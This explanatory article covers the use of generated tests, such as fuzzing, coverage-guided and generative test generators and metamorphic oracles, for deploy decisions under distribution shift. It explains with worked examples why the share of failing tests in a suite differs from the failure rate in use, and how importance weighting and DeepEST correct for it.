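# Using Generated Tests to Decide Whether to Deploy a Machine-Learning Model When Its Data May Change

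## What is being decided, and why is accuracy on held-out data not enough?

A machine-learning model is a program that a learning algorithm produces by finding patterns in example data. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a customer record or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a category, a number or a reply. Nobody writes the model's rules, and often nobody can work them out by inspecting the model, so developers rely on testing to learn what it does. A test generator is a program that creates or alters inputs to find ones on which the model fails. How useful its results are to someone deciding whether to release the model depends on exactly what is being decided and on what the usual accuracy score does not measure.

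### The decision

Suppose a car maker has trained a camera-based pedestrian detector and is deciding whether to put it on the road. The detector does well in clear weather and badly in fog, and the maker does not know how much fog its customers will drive through.

The maker has four options. It can deploy the detector as it stands, deploy it within limits (clear weather only, say), repair it with more foggy images and test it again, or withhold it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises in its AI Risk Management Framework that such a decision should rest on the risks, impacts, costs and benefits in the particular context, with a broad set of interested parties having their say. In NIST's *Manage*, the part of the accompanying playbook that deals with responses to risk, the agency asks organisations to determine explicitly whether deployment should proceed. It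 lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Withholding the detector avoids the risk, while repairs and limits mitigate it, and a maker who deploys accepts whatever remains. (NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook.)

Operating limits change what the tests have to show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how such limits are used for robots and vehicles. Developers write down the conditions the system must cope with, such as levels of rain or a maximum wind speed, and any claim of safety holds only within these limits. Independent testers then check the model before release, and if it misses its requirements, the team gathers more data or redefines the requirements. The paper's example is a traffic-sign reader in a car for the European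 market. A Chinese sign lies outside its operating limits, while a rare European sign lies inside them but may appear too seldom in the training images for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn some other sign because of how its developers set up the training. These errors would look the same in a list of wrong answers, but the developers would need to enforce the limits for the first, collect more data for the second and retrain the model for the third.

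### Old data and data in use

Training data are the examples from which the algorithm learns. Developers hold back other examples, the held-out test data, so that memorising the training data is not enough for a good score. Data in use are whatever the model receives after release. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the held-out set is often just a random part of the collection that also supplied the training data, and that nothing guarantees the data in use will represent the same population.

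Once a model is in use, its data also tend to arrive without the correct answers. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give everyday examples: a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, a lender hears of a default months after granting the loan, and a subscription service recognises a lost customer only after a period of inactivity. Before release, the team has no such feedback.

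A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, write P for the distribution that produced the historical data and Q for the distribution that the decision will actually meet. Here each draw is a pair (x, y), an input and its right answer. Let f be the model and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, a penalty for returning f(x) when the right answer is y. The quantity that matters for deployment is the expected loss under Q:

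R_Q(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from Q.

If the loss is 1 for every failure and 0 otherwise, R_Q(f) is the failure rate in use: the probability that the model fails on the next input it meets. What the team can compute is an average over n held-out examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where each (xᵢ, yᵢ) comes from P.

This average estimates R_P(f), the expected loss under the old distribution, and held-out accuracy is 1 minus the average. A larger held-out set brings R̂ closer to R_P but doesn't reduce the difference between R_P and R_Q. A team that doubles its test set of clear-weather images will know more precisely how the detector performs in clear weather, but not how it performs in other weather.

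Cheng and colleagues list ordinary reasons why Q differs from P, including a new region, season or market. They give the example of a shopkeeper who orders stock according to past demand. The shop runs out when demand rises and is left with unsold goods when it falls, even though the calculation was correct for the old data.

The same thing happens to trained models. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) covers classifiers that tell machine-written text from human writing. In one experiment, the researchers trained a detector on nine of the ten subject domains in a benchmark called MAGE and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. In all ten rounds, the detector scored well below its level on familiar domains. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but its scores on unfamiliar domains stayed far below those on familiar ones. *When not to use machine learning*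 (2022) argues that test data should represent the real deployment scenario, which is sound advice where a team can get such data. The car maker would need labelled images of the fog its customers will meet, in the proportions they will meet it.

In theory, there is no limit to how far R_Q can lie from R_P. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that, without further assumptions, a change in the data can degrade performance to any degree. A held-out score therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use until the team assumes something about how the data will change. The paper adds that data change constantly in practice and that many of the changes do little harm. Machine-learning systems also tend to fail silently, since a model returns an answer whether or not the input is familiar.

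### Ways in which data change

Researchers call any difference between P and Q a distribution shift, and they sort shifts by which part of the distribution moves. The joint probability of an input and its right answer splits in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y).

In a **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when a person looks darker but should still be labeled a person. Extra fog and blur from a worn camera mounting are also covariate shifts.

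In a **label shift**, the distribution of labels, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses the standard example of infectious disease, where prevention makes infections rarer but infected patients still show the same signs. A diagnostic model trained during an epidemic will then tend to predict the disease too often.

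In a **concept shift**, P(y | x) changes. Suppose a recession makes borrowers with the same income and debts more likely to default than before. The application forms look the same, but the right prediction for many of them is now different.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. It also reports the criticism that the pure types often fail to describe real tasks, where several things change at once. Fog, for instance, may make images murkier and also keep people indoors, so that fewer images contain a pedestrian. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three categories to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators.

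The type of shift matters because the visible size of a shift is a poor guide to the damage it does. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests this directly on tabular foundation models, which make predictions from rows and columns of data. The researchers produced label shift by skewing the class proportions, and concept shift by swapping the class labels while leaving the inputs alone. The label shifts barely changed accuracy, yet a detector that monitored the inputs flagged them wherever they altered the class mix. The concept shifts destroyed accuracy, but the detector reacted no more than it did to unchanged data, except on one dataset where the sampling had slightly disturbed the inputs. Swapping labels wholesale is more extreme than most natural changes, but even a mild change can't be detected from the inputs if only the right answers change. Generated tests also miss such changes when they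 take their expected answers from old labels.

Even the type of shift can be hard to identify from the data. Leest and colleagues study a music service whose model predicts from listening activity which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, and those people are more likely to leave. It can also fall because a database join has failed and filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. In the first case, the old relation between recorded activity and leaving still holds. In the second, a zero no longer reliably means that someone isn't listening, so for the model the change amounts to a concept shift, even though the subscribers have not changed. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) with a method that assumes covariate shift. The estimate was off by 0.01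 on average when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed, which was worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had happened.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two goals of software testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects so that someone can remove them, and so favours inputs that seem likely to cause failures. In operational testing, the tester wants to know how reliable the program already is, and so picks inputs with the same probabilities as in real use and observes any failures. Test generators do debug testing. They produce a failure-seeking suite, a set of tests included because the model is likely to fail on them, whereas operational testing needs a representative sample.

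*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats fault detection and performance estimation for neural networks as two different optimisation problems. In both, a team has a large pool of unlabelled inputs and can label only a few. To detect faults, it should pick the inputs on which the model's accuracy is lowest, whereas to estimate performance, it should pick those on which accuracy is closest to accuracy on the whole pool. No single selection is best for both unless the model does about equally badly across the pool. The paper treats choosing examples for retraining as a third objective. It compares 15 selection methods, of which earlier work had studied nine for only one objective and none for all three.

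A **failure** is a wrong or unacceptable output on one input. The **operating profile** says how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Frankl and colleagues combine the two in a formula for the probability θ that a program fails on an input from the profile:

θ = Σ Q(t) · ν(t), summed over all inputs t, where ν(t) is 1 if the program fails on t and 0 if it does not.

This is the expected loss from above in a simpler setting. Their Q covers only inputs, because a conventional specification determines the right answer to each. For a learned model, Q covers both inputs and right answers, and the operating profile is the input part. The chance of getting through N independent uses without a failure is then (1 − θ)^N, so a model that fails on one input in a thousand has only about a 37% chance of handling a thousand inputs without a mistake. Frankl and colleagues concede that a detailed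 profile is usually out of reach and that even a crude one takes developers considerable effort. They also don't consider the consequences of failures. The car maker would want a loss that weighs a missed pedestrian differently from needless braking, though both are failures.

A **fault** is the underlying cause that several failures may share, and it is much less well defined than a failure. Frankl and colleagues argue that, in practice, programmers identify a fault by the change that made the failures go away. Another team might change the same program differently and so count different faults. They therefore prefer the term "failure region", meaning the set of failing inputs that a given change corrects. Faults are even harder to identify in a trained model, which has no faulty line of code. Zhang and colleagues group the wrongly predicted inputs by similarity and count each cluster as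 one fault. This works as long as inputs in the same cluster fail for the same reason. A hundred misses in fog may come from one fault or several, and the number of faults affects how much a repair will achieve.

Each of these counts requires an **oracle**, the rule or person that determines the right output for a test input. Frankl and colleagues assume a perfect one. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) write in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that machine learning usually has no reliable oracle for most test inputs, and that the right outputs are not known beforehand. Held-out data avoid this problem because someone has already labelled them. A newly generated image has no label, so a tester must either pay a person to supply one or use a rule, such as that adding fog to a photograph of a pedestrian does not remove the pedestrian.

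## How do test generators find failures?

Adding fog to a photograph does not remove a pedestrian from it, so a program can add fog to a labelled photograph in a thousand ways and check the model's answer each time without needing a new label. Most test generators repeat this step many times and use each result to decide what to try next. The idea comes from fuzzing, which tests ordinary software by feeding it large numbers of random inputs to run as much of the code as possible and cause crashes.

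### The search loop

A team gives the generator a model, a set of seeds (inputs for which the team knows the right answers), a list of permitted alterations, an oracle, a scoring rule and a limit on time or on the number of runs. The generator then works through a loop:

1. Take a seed that the model handles correctly.
2. Alter it.
3. Run the model on the altered input.
4. Compare the output with the oracle's answer. If the output is wrong, save the input as a failure.
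5. Otherwise, score the altered input by how promising it is as a starting point.
6. Keep promising inputs, discard the others, and return to step 2 (or to step 1 for a new seed) until the budget runs out.

The generator produces a failure-seeking suite, which consists of the inputs on which the model failed, usually with the seed, the alterations and the wrong output for each.

A common scoring rule measures how close the model came to a mistake. Image classifiers give each possible class a confidence between 0 and 1 and return the class with the highest. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, subtract the highest confidence in any other class from the confidence in the expected one:

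s(x) = p_expected(x) − max p_i(x), where i runs over all the other classes.

A score near 1 means the model is confidently right, a score near 0 means two classes are almost tied, and a negative score is a failure. The generator therefore looks for alterations that lower the score.

Suppose the car maker's detector has to choose between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The seed is a clear photograph of a person crossing a road. The detector gives "pedestrian" a confidence of 0.94 and "no pedestrian" 0.06 (invented numbers), so s = 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88.

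- **Round one.** The generator adds light fog. The confidences become 0.81 and 0.19, and s falls to 0.62. The answer is still right, but the score has improved, so the generator keeps the foggy image.
- **Round two.** It brightens the foggy image. The confidences become 0.86 and 0.14, and s rises to 0.72. The generator discards this version and goes back to the foggy one.
- **Round three.** It adds motion blur to the foggy image. The confidences become 0.46 and 0.54, so s = −0.08. The detector now answers "no pedestrian", while the oracle still expects a pedestrian. The generator saves the image as a failure.

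The maker now knows that the detector fails on this photograph with light fog and a certain amount of blur, but it has learned nothing about how many journeys will have both.

Real tools elaborate on each step. The search that Maryam and colleagues built works on many candidates at once. It keeps the lowest-scoring ones, splices pairs of them into new candidates and adds random changes, which double in size whenever the best score stops improving. The choice of seeds also matters. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) measured the share of available seeds that led to at least one failure. It was only 7% with the selection rule of TensorFuzz, an early fuzzing tool, because the rule kept choosing the same few seeds. It was 65% with the rule of DeepHunter, a widely used tool, and 78% with a new rule that spreads the effort more evenly. A tool can therefore find many failures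 using only a small part of the seed data.

### Oracles that need no new labels

The rule about fog is a **metamorphic relation**, a statement of how the right output should respond when the input changes in a known way. Usually the output should stay the same, so if T is the alteration and the seed x has the right answer y, the model f fails when f(T(x)) ≠ y. Other relations allow the output to change in only one direction. For instance, a loan model should not predict a higher risk of default just because an applicant's income rises.

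Some tools do not need labels even for the seeds. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compares the model's answer on a seed, f(x), with its answer on the altered seed, f(T(x)), and reports a failure when the two differ. If the alteration is too small to see, at least one of the answers must be wrong. The comparison does not show which one, and it misses every case where the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

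An older approach compares the outputs of several models. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran three networks built for the same task on each generated input and treated any disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong. This method requires comparable models, which a team may not have, and it can't detect a mistake that all of them make.

Each method reduces the amount of labelling needed by making an assumption. A metamorphic relation holds only if altering the input doesn't change the correct answer. This assumption fails if, for example, the added fog is thick enough to hide the pedestrian from a human driver too.

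### What steers the search

A generator can use the score s to steer its search towards wrong answers. It can also look for inputs on which the model is uncertain. On these inputs s is close to zero, and they lie near the model's decision boundary, where a small change flips the answer. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) locates the boundary by blending an image of one class with features of a rival class. A binary search then finds the smallest blending weight at which the classifier changes its answer. Targeting one likely rival usually takes fewer runs than searching for a change to any other class.

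Other objectives reward inputs that make the model behave in new ways, whether or not they bring it closer to a mistake. The best known is **neuron coverage**, which Pei and colleagues introduced by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, since nearly every input runs the same code. In most of the systems they examined, one random input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. They count a neuron as activated when its output exceeds a threshold t. For a set of tests T and a network with neurons N:

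NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

A neuron counts as covered if at least one test activates it above the threshold, a definition *RobOT* (2021) also uses. If a picture of a red car activates five neurons in a network of eight, the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. A second picture raises the coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three.

Later criteria divide the behaviour more finely, and Vekariya and colleagues describe two. The first, *k*-multisection neuron coverage, splits the range of values each neuron produced on the training data into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. The second, neuron boundary coverage, counts values outside that range. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) lists several more, including one that follows paths through the network, but argues that high coverage does not show that a testing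 method is effective.

The case for using coverage as a guide assumes that tests are likely to uncover more errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, makes this assumption explicit and lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Whether a team can also use coverage to decide when to stop testing is a separate question.

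**Surprise** measures how unusual a model's neuron activations for a new input are compared with those produced by the training data (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020, *SINVAD*). One version estimates the density of training activations around the new one, with lower density meaning higher surprise. Surprise is an appealing guide for a team worried about distribution shift because it favours inputs unlike the training data. However, an input that produces unusual activations may be one that customers would never supply.

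Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria for guiding the same fuzzing loop on four image datasets. The criteria led to similar coverage, even when it was measured by criteria that the search had not targeted, and to similar gains when the researchers retrained the models on the failures. Searches took about 128 minutes on average with the fastest criterion, which relies mainly on the centre of each class in the network's internal representation. Criteria that track individual neurons took much longer. Plain neuron coverage took almost nine times as long as the fastest criterion, and *k*-multisection coverage took more than two days.

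Diversity among failures matters because, as Pei and colleagues warned, a search that looks only for wrong answers may find different manifestations of one root cause. They used neuron coverage to steer the search towards other weaknesses, while other tools measure the distance between failing inputs and favour those that are further apart. Diversity can conflict with realism. Merabishvili and colleagues tested truncation, which pulls generated images towards the average image to make them look more realistic. In their blending experiments on handwritten digits, the average visual distance between the images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.143 at the strongest setting.

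### What the search alters

**Pixels.** The first generators for neural networks changed pixel values directly. DeepXplore starts with an image that all its networks place in the same class c. It picks one network, F_j, and a neuron n that no test has yet activated, and then changes the image x to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x), with the sum over all k ≠ j.

Here F_k(x)[c] is the confidence of network k in class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms keep the other networks predicting the original class while pushing F_j away from it. The last term raises coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms. DeepXplore uses gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel affects the total and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but changes the weights instead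 of the input.

Without restrictions, this process could produce any pattern of pixels, so Pei and colleagues allowed only changes such as lightening or darkening the whole image, covering one rectangle, or adding small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but when the image was slightly darker, it steered right, into the guard rail.

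DLFuzz applies a similar calculation to a single network. It keeps mutated images that raise coverage and mutates them further, so one seed can yield several failures. On the smallest digit classifier, it produced 47 failing images from 20 seeds, compared with 20 failing images for DeepXplore. Some of DLFuzz's failing images are variations on the same picture.

Gradient methods need access to the network's internals. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls this white-box access and contrasts it with black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Black-box tools usually offer fewer settings but work with more kinds of model. A company that buys a model without its weights has to use black-box tools. Current fuzzers are also no longer limited to tiny pixel changes. FuzzInsight's alterations include fog, rain,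 motion blur and contrast changes, which affect the whole image.

**The latent space of a generative model.** Most arrangements of pixels look like static, so searching over pixels directly tends to produce noise. In Sinvad, Kang and colleagues instead searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. The latent space is the set of all these lists. Because the decoder has learned from real images, most of the lists decode to something that resembles a real image.

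The search added a random amount to one number in the latent list, decoded the result, and kept the change if it brought the image closer to a chosen level of surprise. It then moved on to the next number. A comparison version did the same with raw pixels. Both versions came equally close to the target, but the pixel search produced a picture without any overall structure, while the latent search produced something that looked like a digit.

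Mzoughi and colleagues tried to adapt Sinvad's VAE to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but could not. Researchers have since turned to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. Maryam and colleagues used all three kinds of generator in the same search loop. VAEs were good enough for handwritten digits, while diffusion models did best on complex photographs. The diffusion model receives a text prompt that names the intended class, and that class serves as the expected answer, so the oracle now also depends on whether the generated image matches the prompt.

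*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a tool that starts from random noise rather than a seed photograph. HyNeA leaves a trained diffusion model unchanged and attaches an auxiliary network that influences each step of the image's creation. For every test, it generates an image, runs the model under test, and works backwards from the result to adjust the auxiliary network, repeating this until the image causes the intended mistake. It doesn't require examples of similar failures. In experiments on classification and object detection, HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than existing generative tools in a comparable running time.

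**Editable models of the domain.** Some tools describe an input by a few meaningful parameters, such as the control points of the curves that form a digit or the settings of a driving simulator, so a person can name each change, such as a sharper bend. DeepJanus, the tool in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), searches for pairs of similar inputs that the system treats differently, favouring pairs that are far apart from one another. Together the pairs trace the "frontier of behaviours" in the title. For a lane-keeping system, the frontier would show roughly how sharp a bend can become before the car leaves its lane, which helps in setting operating limits. The approach works only as well as the simulator or drawing model behind it, as Merabishvili and colleagues also point out.

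**Combinations of perturbations.** A detector may work in fog alone and with motion blur alone but fail when both occur, as in the worked example. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests such combinations systematically. A user chooses several perturbations and a set of severity levels for each. Three perturbations with six levels each, including zero, give 6³ = 216 combinations. The result for each combination is the share of labelled examples that the model still classifies correctly.

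The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of perturbations, so TestifAI runs only those with one or two active perturbations and predicts the results for the rest. Because perturbations often interact, it makes these predictions with a second model trained on the results for single perturbations and pairs. If perturbations acted independently, multiplication would be enough, and a model that stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of the examples under three separate perturbations would stay correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. In experiments on four image tasks and one language task, TestifAI predicted average accuracy under three or four perturbations with an error below 7% and needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. It produces a map of accuracy across conditions, which is more useful than a list of individual failures to a maker deciding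 where to set limits.

Text generators use the same kinds of rule as image generators. Arif and colleagues mention misspellings, swapped words and paraphrases as changes that should not alter the right answer. CheckList, an early tool for testing language models, also uses templates. A tester writes a sentence with gaps, lists the words that can fill them and states the expected answer, and each template then produces many labelled tests. AdaTest later added a language model that proposes further tests for a person to accept or reject.

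*Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) presents SMART, a tool that tests classifiers on tabular data without creating new inputs. A language model reads a description of the task and the columns, then suggests groups on which the classifier may do badly, with a reason for each. SMART turns each suggestion into a filter and checks it against labelled records. In a healthcare example, the language model suggested that the classifier would do worse on elderly patients and on those with several illnesses. For the first group, SMART selected patients aged 72 or over and found a statistically significant gap of 19 percentage points from average accuracy. For the second, the gap was under 3 points and the data did not support the suggestion.

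Earlier tools search every combination of columns and values. With so many comparisons, the model appears to do badly on some groups by chance, and a statistical correction strict enough to remove these false findings can also hide real weaknesses. SMART avoids much of this problem by testing fewer and more plausible groups. Rauba and colleagues checked it on simulated data with five groups by damaging a model's predictions for some of them. When they damaged the predictions for one group, SMART always found that group, while the other tools missed it in 5% to 75% of runs. When they damaged the predictions for three, SMART missed 38% of the damaged groups and the other tools missed at least 68%.

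SMART depends on column names that the language model can interpret. It uses only records that already have labels, so it needs no metamorphic relation but can't show what the classifier would predict for patients unlike any in the data.

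## Why does the share of failed tests not give the failure rate in use?

If a generator saves only failing inputs, the failure rate on the resulting suite is 100%, however good the model is. The share of failures among all the inputs the generator tried is lower, but a better scoring rule or a longer run can raise it without any change to the model. The failure rate in use depends on the model and the operating profile, and the search does not use the operating profile.

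### The mix in the suite and the mix in use

Suppose that 1% of the images the pedestrian detector meets in use are foggy and 99% are clear. The detector fails on 40% of the foggy images and 1% of the clear ones (all the detector figures in this section are invented). Its failure rate in use is then

θ = 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0040 + 0.0099 = 0.0139, or 1.39%.

Clear images account for about 70% of the failures in use. The detector fails on them far less often than on foggy images, but clear images are 99 times as common.

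A generator that looks for near-mistakes will soon concentrate on fog. Suppose it produces 900 foggy images and 100 clear ones, and the images in each group are typical of that weather. The detector fails on about 360 of the foggy images and one of the clear ones, so it fails about 36% of the 1,000 tests. That is 26 times the failure rate in use. The suite gives the right failure rates for fog and for clear weather, but its share of foggy images is much larger than the share in use.

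To put this generally, let G(t) be the probability that a test in the suite is input t. As before, ν(t) is 1 if the model fails on t and 0 if it does not. The share of failed tests estimates

Σ G(t) · ν(t), while the failure rate in use is θ = Σ Q(t) · ν(t).

As with held-out data, adding more tests in the same proportions does not bring the share of failures closer to the failure rate in use. With 90,000 foggy images and 10,000 clear ones, the detector would still fail on about 36% of them.

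### Weighting the tests

If the maker knows both Q and G, it can correct for the difference. Multiplying and dividing each term of θ by G(t) changes nothing:

θ = Σ Q(t) · ν(t) = Σ G(t) · [Q(t) / G(t)] · ν(t).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from G, in which each failure counts Q(t)/G(t) times. The maker can therefore estimate θ from n tests in the suite:

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(tᵢ) · ν(tᵢ), where w(t) = Q(t) / G(t).

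This is called **importance weighting**. Each test's weight is how often its kind occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in the suite. The calculation for the fog suite follows.

| | Foggy | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in use | 1% | 99% |
| Share of images in the suite | 90% | 10% |
| Weight of each image | 0.01 / 0.90 ≈ 0.011 | 0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9 |
| Failures in the suite | 360 | 1 |
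| Weighted failures | 4.0 | 9.9 |

The weighted failures add up to 13.9 in 1,000 tests, which gives back 1.39%.

The estimate is right on average but imprecise, because a single clear image supplies 9.9 of the 13.9 weighted failures. By chance, 100 clear images will contain no failures about 37% of the time, and the estimate will then be 0.40%. With two failures, it will be 2.38%. The standard error, the typical size of such chance errors, is about 0.99 percentage points, compared with 0.37 points for 1,000 images drawn at random from real use. The suite contains few images of clear weather, where most of the failures in use will occur, because most of its images show fog.

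Including slightly more foggy images than occur in normal use would make the estimate more precise. The most precise estimate from 1,000 images uses about 47 foggy ones, nearly five times their natural share, and has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. This allocation, called Neyman allocation, samples each kind of input in proportion to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within that kind.

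### What weighting requires

Weighting test results to estimate the failure rate in use requires knowing the operating profile, the proportion of use that each condition makes up. If fog makes up 5% of driving, the failure rate in use is 2.95%, but a maker who weights the suite for 1% fog will report less than half of that. Proportions are especially hard to find for large language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) substitutes benchmark datasets for the operating profile and uses their relative sizes as the proportions. It warns that such substitutes are not suitable for real deployments and that deriving profiles from actual usage raises new difficulties. Choosing weights is a further problem when the future mix is unknown.

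The suite must cover every kind of input that occurs in use. Suppose another 1% of driving takes place in snow, the detector fails on half the snowy images, and the suite contains none. G is then zero for snow, so there are no snow failures to weight. The estimate omits half a percentage point of the failure rate, and reweighting the other images cannot restore it.

**Fair sampling within each kind.** The foggy images in the suite have to be typical of the fog that customers meet. A generator doesn't choose them that way, since it keeps the foggy images that lower the detector's score. Suppose it picks the hardest ones, so that the detector fails on 70% of them instead of 40%. The weighted estimate becomes

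0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0169, or 1.69%.

The calculation includes both clear and foggy images in the right proportions, so nothing in it shows the error. The error is small only because fog is rare. If the search also picked clear images that are hard for the model, and the failure rate among clear test images rose from 1% to 10%, the estimate would rise to 10.6%. Dividing fog into light fog, dense fog and fog at night would reduce the problem, but each new kind needs its own proportion, and the search could still pick too many hard images within each kind.

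In principle, the maker could weight each image separately instead of by kind. To do this, it would need the probability that the search would produce that image. That probability depends on the seeds, the random alterations and the model's outputs for every earlier image, and a typical generator does not calculate it.

Survey statisticians avoid this problem by using a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) starts from such a sample but notes that evidence from deployed systems often doesn't come from one. Conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, an automatic flag or a reviewer's interest. The paper shows the consequences in PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models in which the users graded every response. A moderate bias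 persisted as the number of sampled responses grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A team would face the same problem if it added more complaints to its test set or ran its generator for longer.

### How large the error can be

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of selection alone. The 15 methods they study choose inputs from existing pools instead of generating them, so the results do not depend on whether a generator can make realistic images. The study covers 1,640 scenarios across 13 models and five kinds of shift. In each, a method picks 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs for labelling, and the researchers compare the model's accuracy on these inputs with its accuracy on the whole pool.

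The first setting involves no shift. The model is LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST and gets 94.86% of the 10,000 test images right. DeepGini, a method that picks the images on which the network is least certain, found 68.75 mispredictions on average over the four budgets, compared with 6.75 for random choice. But accuracy on DeepGini's selection differed from accuracy on the full test set by 51.94 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for random choice. A team that used DeepGini's selection to estimate overall accuracy would have concluded that the network was right about 43% of the time.

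Over all 22 classification settings, the method that found the most mispredictions also gave the worst accuracy estimates. This method, a version of surprise based on distances between neuron activations, selected an average of 125 inputs, and the model failed on an average of 105 of them. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 73 points. Random selection gave estimates with the smallest average error, 1.97 points.

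The error can also make a model look better than it is. In one setting, half the pool was adversarial images, altered to fool the network, and the network was right on about 50% of the pool. The surprise method selected only images that the network got wrong, so the estimated accuracy was zero. When images were selected for neuron coverage instead, the network failed on fewer than two of them on average, and the estimate was about 48 points too high. A team therefore can't assume that the share of failed tests is at least as high as the failure rate in use, unless it knows in which direction its selection method biases the estimate.

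The surprise method still had a large error when more labels were used. For a network that classifies film reviews, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of labels from 50–200 to 500–1,000. The average error fell from 4.12 to 1.29 points with random choice, but only from 80.83 to 66.37 points with the surprise method.

For estimating performance, the study recommends methods that encourage diversity. The two best of these had average errors of 2.16 and 2.19 points in classification, slightly worse than random choice. Random choice is also much faster and comes with a standard formula for its margin of error. (The methods that helped most with retraining were different again.)

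### Looking for failures and correcting for it

Random choice also has a weakness, because most of the labels go to inputs the model handles correctly. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested a digit classifier that was right on 99% of its inputs. When few inputs were labelled, 18 of 30 random samples contained no failures, so they wrongly suggested an accuracy of 100% and were useless for repairing the model.

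Their method, DeepEST, looks for failures but keeps track of how likely it was to pick each input. It needs a pool of N unlabelled inputs and a warning signal for each, such as low confidence or high surprise, which the team can compute without a label. DeepEST draws the first input at random. At each later step it makes a targeted draw with probability 0.8, favouring inputs whose warning signals suggest a cluster of failures, and a purely random draw with probability 0.2. If a_k(i) is the chance that a targeted draw at step k picks input i, the overall chance is

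q_k(i) = 0.8 · a_k(i) + 0.2 / (N − k + 1).

A person then labels the input. Let y be 1 if the model failed on it and 0 if not. DeepEST estimates the failure rate of the whole pool as

z_k = (1/N) · (failures found before step k + y / q_k(i)),

and the final estimate is the average over all steps. Dividing by q_k(i) does the same job as the weights in the fog example. A failure that DeepEST had a 1 in 500 chance of picking stands for 500 failures in the pool, and one that it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking stands for 10,000.

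The random draws give every remaining input some chance of selection, so the method satisfies the coverage condition within the pool. They also limit the weights by keeping q_k(i) to at least a fifth of its value in a purely random draw, so no failure can count for more than five times as much as it would in such a draw.

With 200 labels from a pool of 10,000 digits, the version of DeepEST that relies on confidence found about 65 of the 132 images that one network got wrong, whereas random sampling found fewer than three. On the least accurate of the five networks, it found 131 failures and random sampling found 57. The paper's headline claim of 5 to 30 times as many failures holds only for the three most accurate networks. The methods had broadly similar errors in estimated accuracy. A version of DeepEST that combines confidence with surprise was best on three of the five networks.

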